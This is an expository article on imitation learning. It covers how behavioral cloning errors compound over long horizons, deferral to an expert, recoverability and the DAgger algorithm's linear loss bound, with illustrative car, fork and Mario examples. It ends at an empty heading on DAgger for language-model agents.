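# Compounding imitation error over long horizons, and how the granularity of deferral changes it

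## Imitators, experts, mistakes and queries

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying someone or something that already does it well. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call the source of the copied behavior the "expert". The expert may be a human driver, a slow planning program or another neural network. The trained policy is the imitator. The method is appealing when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, mention robotic grasping, where a person can easily demonstrate a grasp but it is hard to write down a numerical score that would lead a machine to the same grasp.

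Other papers use "demonstrator", "supervisor", "mentor" or "teacher" for the same role. The survey avoids "teacher" because it is a term from knowledge distillation, where one network learns to reproduce another's full set of probabilities. At a crossroads, the distilled network would receive "80% right, 20% left", while an imitator would receive only the single action "right" for that state.

### A car in its lane

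Suppose a car has to stay in its lane for 100 steps. At each step, the car's state consists of its position across the lane, its heading and the shape of the road ahead. The driver picks an action, which is to steer left, hold straight or steer right. The next state depends on the current state and the action, and perhaps also on chance, such as a gust of wind. Each step spent in the lane earns one point of reward.

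An episode is one attempt from a fresh start, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. Here H = 100 and a perfect episode scores 100. Some authors write T for the horizon, but T is more useful for the total length of a single run that never resets. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The expert and the imitator each have one. Theorists call this setup an episodic Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action.

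The car and its numbers are an illustration, but Foster and colleagues built a similar car environment for their experiments. Their car moves forward one cell per step on a grid of lanes, and it can stay in its lane or shift left or right to avoid obstacles. It earns one point for reaching its goal, and a collision sends it to a state it can never leave.

A text generator fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. An answer of 100 tokens is an episode with H = 100. In pre-training, language models learn to predict the next token of existing text, which is a form of imitation learning with the source of the text as the expert. A car that has drifted can steer back to where it was, but an emitted token stays in the state, and the model can only correct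 it with later tokens.

### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to train an imitator is behavioral cloning. The expert performs n episodes, and the learner uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. One version picks the policy that disagrees with the expert on the fewest recorded steps. The more common version minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log(1/p) over all the steps, where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. A policy that always gives the expert's action probability 1 has zero loss, and one that always gives it probability 1/2 has a loss of about 0.69 per step.

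The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. When an imitator is in control, its own actions determine which states it reaches, and these are its on-policy states. They would match the expert's states if it acted exactly like the expert, but no imitator learns that perfectly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found a clear example in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well away. The imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that never occurred in the expert's play. More recordings of the same expert did not help. A low error rate on the expert's states therefore does not guarantee a low error rate on on-policy states, and in the worst case the damage grows with the square of the horizon.

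Many of the theorems about this problem assume realizability, which means that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy. Even when this holds, training may not find that policy. Foster and colleagues ensured realizability in their experiments by giving the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, with fresh random weights. In practice, the assumption can easily fail. If a human driver glances at the mirror and the imitator has only a forward camera, the driver's choices depend on something the imitator cannot see, and no policy in its class will match them all. In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, a person steered a racing kart, while the imitator computed its steering as a linear function of a shrunken game image. There may be no linear function of those pixels that steers as the person did.

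### Mistakes, loss and the chance of any mistake

A mistake is a step at which the executed action differs from the one the expert would have taken in that state. For example, a car that has drifted to the left edge and now steers right is not making a mistake, because the expert would also steer right from there, even though it held straight at the same moment on its own run.

The definition works well when the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. It works less well when the expert acts at random. An expert that passes a traffic cone on the left or the right with equal probability will disagree with a perfect copy of itself half the time, so Foster and colleagues stop counting disagreements when they turn to random experts. Continuous actions cause a milder problem. Two steering angles almost never match exactly, so researchers measure the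 distance between them, or count a difference only above some threshold.

Loss is a separate quantity, defined as J(expert) − J(imitator) and measured in points, where J is the average total reward a policy collects in an episode. Foster and colleagues call it regret, and Li and Zhang (2024) call it suboptimality in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. The imitator usually never observes the reward. The expert doesn't have to be the best possible driver, so an imitator that departs from a mediocre expert can, by luck, collect more reward and have a negative loss.

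It is easy to slide from mistakes to loss, and from either one to a third quantity, the probability that an episode contains any mistake. With M for the number of mistakes in an episode and R for the most reward that an episode can pay, the three are related as follows:

- P(M ≥ 1) ≤ average of M ≤ H × P(M ≥ 1)
- loss ≤ R × P(M ≥ 1)

The first line holds because an episode with any mistakes has at least one and at most H. The second is a step in the analysis by Foster and colleagues. The imitator acts as the expert would until its first mistake, so only episodes with a mistake can fall short of the expert, and by at most R.

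These inequalities leave a lot of room. The four imitators below are illustrations, all driving the 100-step car.

| Imitator | Average mistakes per episode | Chance of any mistake | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers into the barrier at step 10, every time | 1 | 100% | 90 |
| Fidgets with the wheel near the middle of the lane | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| Errs on 1% of steps, independently | 1 | 63% | at most 63 |
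| Flawless in 99 episodes out of 100, wrong throughout the other | 1 | 1% | at most 1 |

The first car makes one mistake and loses nearly all the possible points, because a wrecked car earns none. It makes no further mistakes because it has no more actions to choose. The second car disagrees with the expert 40 times but never leaves the lane. Three of the four cars make the same number of mistakes on average but have very different losses. The 63% in the third row is 1 − 0.99^100.

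Real tasks differ in how much one wrong action lowers the total score when the expert acts from then on. Theorists call this quantity recoverability and write it μ. Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to complete strings of brackets, with one point if every bracket closes in the right order and none otherwise, so a single misplaced bracket forfeits the episode. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that a robot gripper crossing empty space can differ widely from its human supervisor and do no harm, while the same difference during a grasp is unacceptable. The racing kart lies between these extremes, since the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track and the lap goes on.

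So a claim that a method "reduces errors" is incomplete unless we know which of the three it reduces. A method can halve the average number of mistakes and leave the loss unchanged if it removes only harmless mistakes.

### Asking the expert and letting the expert act

Besides learning from demonstrations, a learner can query the expert. A label query is a request for the expert's action in a particular state, for use in training. It need not change what happens on the road. For example, suppose the car drifts at step 40, holds straight and hits the verge. That evening the driver looks at the recorded frame and marks it "steer right", and the next imitator can learn from that label.

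Li and Zhang distinguish queries in which the expert labels a single state from queries in which it labels every state of an H-step episode. H single-state queries can replace one full-episode query, so a single-state query must take at least 1/H as much effort. They also assume that an interactive label takes C times as much effort as one step of an ordinary demonstration, where C is at least 1 and depends on the application. This makes sense for people, who can drive 100 steps naturally but need some thought to judge one frozen frame out of context.

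When the system defers, it executes the expert's action in place of the imitator's, so the mistake at step 40 never happens and the car continues from a better state. A deferral protects the current episode and may or may not add to the training data, while a label improves later episodes. The same step can involve both. The training procedure of Ross and colleagues collects the expert's label for every state it visits, and an optional setting also lets the expert control the system for a fraction of the time.

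The gate is whatever decides when to defer. Sometimes it is a person who watches and takes over when the driving looks wrong. Hoque and colleagues object that this requires constant attention, which is unworkable when a few people supervise many robots. Their method instead has the robot ask for help in unfamiliar states, and in familiar ones from which it seems unlikely to finish the task.

A gate can fail to fire on a step where the imitator needs help. Its miss rate is the share of such steps on which it doesn't fire. For example, if the imitator would go wrong on 5 of the 100 steps and the gate fires on 4 of those 5, the miss rate is 20%. The one miss is only 1% of all steps, but quoting that figure would make the gate look much better than it is. A gate can also fire when nothing is wrong, which wastes the expert's time but adds no mistakes.

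The time a deferral takes depends on the number of handovers and the number of expert steps. A handover is one transfer of control to the expert, and an expert step is one step that the expert decides. A single handover may contain many expert steps. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) shows with a small calculation why both counts are needed. Suppose each action takes one unit of time and each switch of control, in either direction, takes L units. A supervisor who takes over 10 times for 2 actions each spends 20L + 20 units, while one who takes over twice for 10 actions each spends 4L + 20. Both decide 20 steps, but with an illustrative L of 15, the totals are 320 and 80 units.

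That paper counts the switch back to the robot as well as the switch to the human. *ThriftyDAgger* counts only the switch to the human, which is a handover in the sense used above, and includes the delay in both directions in its L. Under both formulas, expert effort is the number of handovers times the round-trip delay, plus the number of expert steps. The first term dominates when the expert is a person who must stop other work and walk across a warehouse, but it may be close to zero when the expert is a stronger model that answers at once.

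The length of a deferral is therefore a choice. Suppose the gate fires at step 40 of the car's run. The expert could steer for that step only, which requires one handover and one expert step, with another handover if the gate fires again at step 42. It could steer through step 55, until the car is settled, which requires one handover and 16 expert steps. Or the system could have classified the road as too hard for the imitator before the start and given the expert the whole episode, which requires one handover and 100 expert steps.

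For each of these units, a step, a stretch or an episode, we need to know how many mistakes remain in what the system executes and how much expert effort it took. Deferring for a whole episode leaves no mistakes, because by definition the expert makes none, but it uses the most expert steps. The choice between a step and a stretch is less obvious. A longer stretch covers steps on which the gate would not have called the expert, but it also uses the expert on steps that the imitator would have got right.

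## Why the error of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the horizon

To judge any scheme for calling the expert, we need to know how much an imitator can lose over H steps if it never calls. Suppose the imitator learned by behavioral cloning and errs with some small probability ε per step on the states the expert visits.

Supervised learning assumes that the examples met in use come from the same source as the training examples. If that held for a cloned policy with error rate ε per step, its total error over H steps would be about εH. But an imitator breaks the assumption as soon as it acts, because its actions affect which states it meets next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that its errors then compound, and they derived a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

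### The step of the first mistake

Suppose the expert is deterministic, each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and at each of the H steps the imitator's error rate is at most ε on the states the expert reaches at that step. We can group the episodes by the step h at which the imitator makes its first mistake.

Before step h the imitator has done exactly what the expert would do, so it is in a state that the expert could have reached too. The error rate ε therefore still applies, and the first mistake falls on step h with probability at most ε. After that there are no guarantees. The imitator may be somewhere the recordings never covered, and in the worst case it earns nothing at step h or at any later step, which spoils H − h + 1 steps. Adding up over all the possible values of h gives:

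loss ≤ ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps on which it can then lose points. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 5.05 points, compared with the natural guess of 0.1. The same sum also bounds the average number of mistakes, since a first mistake at step h leaves at most H − h steps for further ones.

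Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, derived a quadratic bound at about the same time with a cruder argument. The chance that an episode contains any disagreement with the expert is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so at most a fraction εH of episodes contain one. Each of those episodes can lose at most H points, so the average loss is at most εH². This treats a mistake on the last step as if it had ruined the whole episode, so the bound is about twice the first-mistake sum.

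*Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) gives Ross and Bagnell's bound as εH² too. Ross and Bagnell's ε is the error averaged over all steps, whereas Syed and Schapire's is a limit on the error at each step. With an average, all the errors can fall on the first step, where each can lose a full episode's reward, so the extra factor of two is needed here.

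The εH² bound guarantees a loss of at most one point only if ε is at most 1/H². That is one error in 10,000 steps for H = 100, and one in a million for H = 1000. Judah and colleagues note that, under realizability, the number of examples that ordinary supervised learning needs grows like 1/ε. Keeping the same guarantee on a task ten times as long therefore requires a hundred times as many training examples.

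### A fork with three states

Foster and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell with showing that the quadratic bound is tight for decision processes with only three states, so a better proof could not remove the square. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) draw such a process in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, with a start state and two absorbing states, which no action can leave.

In an illustrative example with a horizon H of 100 steps, each episode starts at a fork. The left branch gives one point per step until the end, and the right branch gives nothing for the rest of the episode. The expert always goes left, but the imitator goes right in 10% of episodes. Only one of the 100 states in each recorded expert episode is the fork, so the imitator's average error rate on the expert's states is 0.1/100 = 0.001. The imitator loses all 100 points in a tenth of its episodes, or 10 points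 on average, which equals 0.001 × 100².

In this example, though, the imitator makes a single decision and nothing compounds afterwards. If we keep the 10% error rate at the fork and lengthen the highway so that H is 200, the loss only doubles, to 20 points, because the average error rate ε has halved. To get four times the loss, we must keep ε at 0.001, which now allows the imitator to go wrong at the fork 20% of the time. So the loss grows with the square of H when ε is fixed, and a fixed ε is a weaker standard on a longer task.

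Does ε stay the same as tasks get longer? Longer episodes contain more recorded steps, so one might hope that it falls. Foster and colleagues show that in general we can't count on this. The standard guarantee on ε improves with the number of recorded episodes but not with their length, because the steps within an episode depend on each other. (They also show that cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids the square in some settings.)

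A second derivation separates the two factors of the horizon. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, study tasks without a fixed end, where a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100. Their argument has two steps:

- An average disagreement of ε on the expert's states can shift the distribution of visited states and actions by up to ε/(1 − γ).
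- Each unit of that shift can change the total reward by up to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest reward for one step.

Multiplying the two gives the square. The same paper compares cloning with generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network learns to distinguish the imitator's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the imitator trains to make them indistinguishable. That method works directly on the visited states, so the first step drops out and the bound is linear in the horizon, but the imitator has to act in the environment during training. The errors in the two bounds are also different quantities, so the bounds can't be compared numerically, and in their 2020 paper Xu and colleagues explicitly decline to call the adversarial method better overall.

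### One error in a thousand steps

The bound is easier to judge next to an exact calculation. Suppose that a car on the road has probability 0.001 of leaving it at each step, regardless of what happened before, and never returns. The car is off the road at step h if it left at that step or earlier, which has probability 1 − 0.999^h. Summing over an episode of H steps gives an average of H − 999 × (1 − 0.999^H) steps off the road.

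| Horizon H | Average spoiled steps | First-mistake bound | Share of steps spoiled | Chance of a flawless episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 5.05 | 4.9% | 90.5% |
| 200 | 18.8 | 20.1 | 9.4% | 81.9% |
| 1000 | 368 | 500.5 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 2000 | 1,136 | 2,001 | 56.8% | 13.5% |

Going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the expected number of spoiled steps by 3.9, close to the 4 that quadratic growth would give. Going from 1000 to 2000 multiplies it by only 3.1. The bound counts the possible first mistakes as if each happened in a different episode, which is nearly true while εH is small, but a car can leave the road only once per episode. At H = 2000 the bound exceeds the length of the episode, so it is uninformative. For very long episodes the growth is linear, because the car drives 999 good steps on average and every step after that is spoiled. About 9,001 steps are spoiled at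 H = 10,000, and about 19,001 at H = 20,000.

The last column is (1 − ε)^H, the chance that an episode contains no mistake. It doesn't measure the loss, though people often quote it as if it did. At H = 100, 9.5% of episodes contain a mistake but only 4.9% of steps are spoiled, because the cars that fail do so about halfway through on average. At H = 2000, only 13.5% of episodes are flawless, yet 43.2% of steps are good. The flawless chance matches the share of spoiled steps at H = 1000 only because εH = 1 there. The loss can't grow exponentially with the horizon, even though the flawless chance shrinks exponentially, because an episode has only H points to lose.

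(1 − ε)^H is the right figure for some tasks. In the bracket-completion task, for instance, the average score is the probability of a flawless answer. But the formula does not distinguish a car that wobbles and then corrects itself from one that ends up in a ditch.

### The premises behind the square

The car in the table was built to satisfy the bound's worst-case assumptions. Most real tasks are kinder in at least one respect.

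A developer can estimate ε by holding back some of the expert's recordings and checking the imitator's predictions against them. That test doesn't cover states outside the recordings, so the derivation assumes that the imitator earns nothing there. This may be because no action would help. In the bicycle-balancing benchmark that Judah and colleagues use, an episode lasts 1000 steps and a fallen bicycle stays down for the rest of it. Each balanced step scores +1 and each fallen step −1, so each fallen step loses 2 points relative to a balanced one, and the bound doubles.

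Alternatively, recovery may be possible but the imitator never learned how, as with the Mario player stuck against an obstacle. Judah and colleagues point out that asking an expert about a bicycle already in an unavoidable fall isn't useful, because no answer can prevent the crash. An expert's answer would help the Mario player a lot, and DAgger, the training procedure of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, collects such answers.

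If the imitator can recover from its mistakes on its own, its loss grows in proportion to the horizon instead of the horizon's square. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the car needs five steps to return to the middle of its lane after a mistake and that, once back, its error rate is 0.001 as before. Over 1000 steps it goes astray about once and loses about 5 points at most, compared with 368 for the car that never returns.

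A low recoverability μ doesn't guarantee that a cloned policy will recover from a mistake, because μ is defined with the expert taking over afterward, whereas the cloned policy has to recover on its own. Even on a task with a very small μ, a cloned policy can stay stuck until the end.

The bound also depends on the reward. Its general form is R × H × ε, where R is the maximum total reward for an episode. If each step is worth one point, R equals H and the bound grows with the square of H. If the only reward is a single point for reaching the goal, R equals 1 and the bound is linear in H. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is 10 points out of 100 in the first case and 0.1 points out of 1 in the second. In both cases the imitator may lose up to a tenth of the available reward, and that fraction grows in proportion to H.

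Finally, the derivation assumed a deterministic expert. For experts that act at random, Syed and Schapire prove a bound of 2√ε × H² times the largest reward for one step. With our usual numbers, that comes to 632 points, although an episode's total reward can't exceed 100. When the expert is close to optimal, they improve the √ε to ε but add another factor of H. That bound is 4εH³ times the largest reward for one step, plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy. The improvement makes sense if we imagine an optimal expert that tosses a coin to choose between two actions. Both actions must be equally good, or the expert wouldn't be optimal. An imitator that always picks the first one therefore loses no reward, even though it disagrees with the expert half the time.

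### Continuous actions can make the growth exponential

The first-mistake argument needs mistakes to be rare, but they usually aren't when actions are real numbers, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that is given n exact points on a curve whose slope never exceeds 1. It can predict the rest of the curve to within about 1/n on average, but in the worst case its chance of predicting a new value exactly is zero, however large n is. If any difference from the expert counts as a mistake, ε is 1, the first mistake falls on step 1, and the bound is useless.

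So we have to measure distances between actions and ask whether small distances stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues show that they may not, even in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. They construct a family of tasks on which a learner can use n demonstrations to reduce its error on the expert's states to a small value ε_n. But for any learning method that produces a smooth policy, the loss on some task in the family is at least a constant times 1.05^H × ε_n, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can bend. An error of 0.001 that grows by 5% per step reaches 0.13 after 100 steps and passes 1 after 142.

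The proof centers on two systems that the learner can't tell apart because the expert's recordings look the same for both. The state has two coordinates, and after the opening step the first is always zero in the recordings. In one of the systems, the first coordinate would grow by itself if it ever left zero, but it also feeds into the second coordinate, which pushes it back. The expert's actions cancel that push. An imitator that copies the expert on the recorded states cancels it too, so it has to supply its own correction for any drift in the first coordinate, with no examples of such drift in the recordings.

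Suppose the imitator responds by adding a times the drift. With the largest parameter value that the construction allows, each step then multiplies the drift by 1.5 + a in one system and by a − 0.875 in the other. For the drift to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, and even the best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the drift grow by about 19% per step in both systems. The drift starts because the imitator's first step must follow a curve that is known only to within ε_n.

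An imitator that did nothing would avoid this growth, because both systems are stable when left alone, but it would not be imitating the expert. Experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues support this. They ran several methods on their hard system, measured the drift in the first coordinate, and found that random actions produced less drift than any learned policy. During training, the plain cloned policy's drift got worse while its error on held-out recordings improved, so a developer who watched only the held-out error would have thought that training was going well.

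This worst-case result assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and has no further contact with the expert or the environment after the demonstrations. It also assumes that the policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and may add only noise that is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of these three restrictions on the policy is enough to avoid the failure in their construction. In their experiments, diffusion policies, which draw actions from a flexible learned distribution, drifted less than plain cloning. Action chunking, in which the robot executes several predicted actions in a row without checking the state between them, helped further and avoided the exponential growth. Both techniques are already popular in robotics, mostly for other reasons.

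Better data can also help. If the expert's recorded states are spread widely enough, for example because the demonstrations were noisy, then plain cloning of a smooth expert has a loss of at most a constant times H times the total error on the expert's states. That total is a sum over H steps, so for a fixed error per step the bound grows with the square of H. The exponential result doesn't apply to imitators that choose from a finite set of actions, such as text generators choosing tokens, and their loss grows at most polynomially with H.

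The lower bound on error is worst for systems that are unstable without control, where it grows like 2^H × ε_n until it reaches a constant ceiling, provided the state has enough coordinates. At that rate, an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps. The bound holds for every kind of policy, including those that remember the whole history, so no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid it.

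## How DAgger gets a linear bound by labelling the learner's own states

All the bounds so far assume the imitator learns only from recordings of the expert. If the expert is still available, it can label the states that the imitator reaches on its own. Training on those labels removes the mismatch between the states seen in training and those met in use.

### Forward training

Ross and Bagnell proposed the most direct way to do this in 2010. Their method, forward training, trains a separate policy for each step of the episode. For the 100-step car it would work as follows:

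1. Start many episodes, have the driver label the starting states, and train policy 1 on those labels.
2. Start new episodes, let policy 1 act at step 1, have the driver label the states that result, and train policy 2 on them.
3. Let policies 1 and 2 act in turn, label the states at step 3, train policy 3, and continue up to policy 100.

When the learner trains policy 40, policies 1 to 39 are already final. If they tend to leave the car a little left of the middle, policy 40 trains on cars in that position, with the label "steer right". Policies 1 to 39 produce both its training states and the states it will face in use, so its error rate in training carries over to use.

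The drawback is that a 1000-step task needs 1000 policies, trained one after another, and the learner can't be used until the last one is finished. Ross and colleagues consider this impractical for most real applications. Ross and Bagnell's other method, SMILe, avoids this problem by starting with the expert in full control and moving a little probability to a newly trained policy in each round. The final policy is a random mixture of all the trained policies, including the poor early ones. In the kart-racing game, it still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

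### The DAgger loop

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) trains a single policy for all steps. In its simplest form:

1. The expert performs some episodes, and the learner trains a first imitator on them by behavioral cloning.
2. The current imitator runs new episodes.
3. The expert labels every state in those episodes with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new imitator on the whole set.
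5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, the learner keeps the imitator that performs best in validation.

Suppose the first imitator drifts to the left edge of the lane and stays there. The first set of recordings has no examples of that position, but the next training set has many, all labelled "steer right". The second imitator may then overcorrect and end up at the right edge. The old data stay in the training set, so the third imitator can learn about the right edge without forgetting the left.

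In the kart game, each round consisted of one lap, or about 1000 labels. The imitator almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15, while a cloned policy did not improve with more laps of the expert's driving. For Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues collected 5000 labels per round. They also tried letting the expert control a share of the steps during data collection, halving that share every round. After 20 rounds, the imitator trained this way travelled an average of 3030 per stage, out of about 4200 to 4300, compared with 2980 when the expert controlled no steps after the first round. They suggest that early data from the imitator alone showed Mario stuck in the same place too often, and that occasional expert actions freed him and made the data more varied. Too much expert control slowed learning, and when the expert's share fell by only 10% per round,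 the imitator was still improving at the end.

### Why one of the imitators must do well

Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this loop produces a good imitator, even though each new imitator may reach states that none of the earlier ones reached. Their proof treats the rounds as an online learning problem.

In each round of online learning, a learner commits to a policy and then finds out how every policy in its class would have scored. The scoring can change in any way from round to round. The learner's average regret is its average error minus the average error of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

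In DAgger, a policy's error in round i is its error rate on the states that imitator i reached. Imitator i is therefore scored on its own on-policy states. Write ε_N for the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds together, and γ_N for the average regret. Then:

average on-policy error of the N imitators ≤ ε_N + γ_N

At least one imitator is no worse than the average, so its on-policy error rate is at most ε_N + γ_N. This holds even if the states keep changing. The last imitator isn't guaranteed to be good, so the loop ends with a validation step.

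The inequality holds for any no-regret algorithm, but DAgger's rule can fail to be one. The rule, called "follow the leader", chooses the policy that best fits all the data so far. Suppose the class has only two policies. Policy A always drifts to the left edge, where only B steers correctly, and B always drifts to the right edge, where only A does. After A drives, B fits the data better. After B drives, the two fit equally well, and if the learner breaks ties in favor of A, the cycle repeats. Each chosen policy is wrong in every state it visits, while either policy is right on half of the combined data, so the regret never falls below 50 percentage points.

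To rule this out, Ross and colleagues assume that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with no flat regions. As batches accumulate, each new one moves the bottom of the bowl less, so the imitator changes less from one round to the next. The kart's linear steering policy satisfies this assumption because its training loss is squared error plus a penalty on large weights. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so for networks the theorem provides a reason to try DAgger but no guarantee.

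The theorem also requires many rounds. With unlimited episodes in each round, the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to H for the regret to fall to about 1/H. With a few episodes per round, the proof requires a number of rounds that grows with H², although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to bring this close to H. The kart needed far fewer rounds, as 15 were enough for laps of about 1000 steps.

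### From on-policy error to loss

We can turn the on-policy error rate into a bound on the loss by imagining 101 runs of the car's 100-step drive, numbered 0 to 100. In run k, the imitator drives the first k steps and the expert drives the rest. The expert drives all of run 0 and the imitator drives all of run 100, so the loss is the sum of the 100 differences in average reward between neighboring runs.

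In runs 39 and 40, the imitator drives the first 39 steps, so the car's state at step 40 has the same distribution in both. At step 40, the expert acts in run 39 and the imitator acts in run 40. The expert drives both runs from step 41 on. If the two actions at step 40 are the same, the runs earn the same reward. If they differ, the difference in reward is the reward lost by taking one wrong action and then having the expert drive. Recoverability measures this loss.

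To define recoverability exactly, let Q_h(s, a) be the average total reward from step h onward when the car is in state s, takes action a, and the expert drives from then on. Then μ is the largest value of

Q_h(s, expert's action) − Q_h(s, a)

over all steps h, states s and actions a, with negative values counted as zero. Foster and colleagues take the maximum over all states, while Ross and colleagues need only the states that the imitator can reach.

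If the imitator's error rate at step h is ε_h on its own states, the difference between neighboring runs is at most μ × ε_h. Adding up the steps gives

loss ≤ μ × (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_H) = μHε

where ε is now the average error rate on on-policy states.

The sum of differences is an exact identity, which *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) credits to Kakade and Langford (2002). It holds for any two policies, so we can swap the roles of expert and imitator. The states then come from the expert's driving, and the loss from each mistake is calculated as if the imitator drives afterwards. That loss can be as large as the number of remaining steps, H − h + 1, which gives the quadratic first-mistake bound for behavioral cloning. DAgger's linear bound therefore depends both on measuring errors on the imitator's states and on using the expert's ability to recover, rather than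 the imitator's.

With ε = 0.001, the bound comes to the following numbers of points, as an illustration:

| Recoverability | H = 100 | H = 200 | H = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| μ = 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| μ = H | 10 | 40 | 1000 |

With μ = 1 and H = 100, the bound is 0.1 points, as we would expect from ordinary supervised learning. With μ = 100, it is 10 points, the same as εH². Doubling the horizon doubles the bound in the first two rows but quadruples it in the last, because μ grows with H there. The bound for a DAgger policy also includes the regret term, which adds at most a constant number of points after enough rounds.

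The average number of mistakes per episode equals εH exactly, whatever μ is, because that is what an average on-policy error rate means.

### When no policy in the class fits

The linear bound is only useful if ε is small. Ross and colleagues assume that for any distribution of states, some policy in the class has a low error rate on it. This holds if the expert is deterministic and the problem is realizable, meaning the expert's own policy is in the class, because that policy makes no mistakes in any state.

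Without realizability, ε_N may stay high however long the loop runs. The policy has to fit the states from all the rounds, including the strange states that early imitators reached and later imitators avoid. A small policy class may have to give up accuracy on useful states to fit these strange ones.

The Mario experiment had several of these problems. The expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The imitator had only features of recent images and used one linear classifier for each of four buttons. DAgger taught it to get unstuck, but the best version still covered only about 70% of an average stage. Some of the shortfall may come from information the imitator never had, which labelling more states can't supply.

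### Mistakes that the expert cannot undo

Ross and colleagues expect μ to stay small when the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would have been in anyway. Their third experiment, on handwriting recognition, is an especially easy case. The imitator read words one letter at a time, using its guess for each letter as an input for the next. If each correct letter earns one point, μ is 1, because an expert reads the next letter correctly whatever the last guess was. DAgger got 85.5% of the letters right, compared with 83.6% for a policy trained with the correct previous letter and 82% for one that read each letter separately. The gains were small, but the previous guess was only a small part of the imitator's input.

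The fork with three states is at the other extreme, where μ is 100 for H = 100. The imitator that took the wrong turn in 10% of episodes has an on-policy error rate of 0.001, so the linear bound is 10 points, which is exactly what the imitator loses. Labels from the bad road don't help. DAgger can still help the imitator learn the right turn, but so can ordinary demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues argue that recoverability often fails in risk-sensitive environments, where some wrong actions do a lot of damage. This is a fair objection to the guarantee, but μ is a maximum, so a single dangerous state is enough to make it large. Suppose the 100-step car makes 0.1 mistakes per episode, and one mistake in a hundred sends it into the barrier and loses 100 points. If the other mistakes lose nothing, the average loss is 0.1 points per episode, but the bound is 10. The exact identity would give the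 right answer, but we would need to know how many points each mistake loses.

### Labels from an expert who isn't steering

DAgger also assumes that the expert's labels match what it would really do. This is easy for a planning program, which can compute an action for any state, but harder for a person who watches a robot and names the right action at each moment. A person steering the robot sees the effect of each small movement and adjusts the next one, but loses that feedback when only labelling, because the robot may do something else. Liu and colleagues say that this is very likely to make the labels worse, and that leaving a half-trained imitator in control raises safety concerns.

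*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) tested ordinary demonstrations against DAgger-style labelling in a grid world and on a physical robot that had to separate objects. It suggests that people find labelling difficult and are prone to mistakes. Labelling could still produce better policies when the learner was a simple model, such as a linear classifier. With enough data and a more expressive model, such as a deep network, demonstrations could do about as well. This makes sense because an expressive model can reach a very low error rate on the expert's states and so leaves them less often.

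If the labels are wrong on a fraction η of the on-policy states, the imitator's true error rate can be as high as ε + η. With μ = 1, H = 100, ε = 0.001 and an illustrative η of 0.01, the bound rises from 0.1 points to 1.1. A learner can average out random labelling errors if it sees many similar states, but it will copy consistent ones.

DAgger also requires many labels. Foster and colleagues bound its loss by a constant times μH × log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of episodes. But the expert labels every state of every episode, so n episodes require nH labels. Twenty rounds of the kart game required about 20,000 labels, and twenty rounds of Mario required 100,000. The bound does not establish whether this takes less expert effort overall than recording more demonstrations, and Foster and colleagues prove that in some settings no interactive method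 can do better than cloning.

### DAgger for language-model agents

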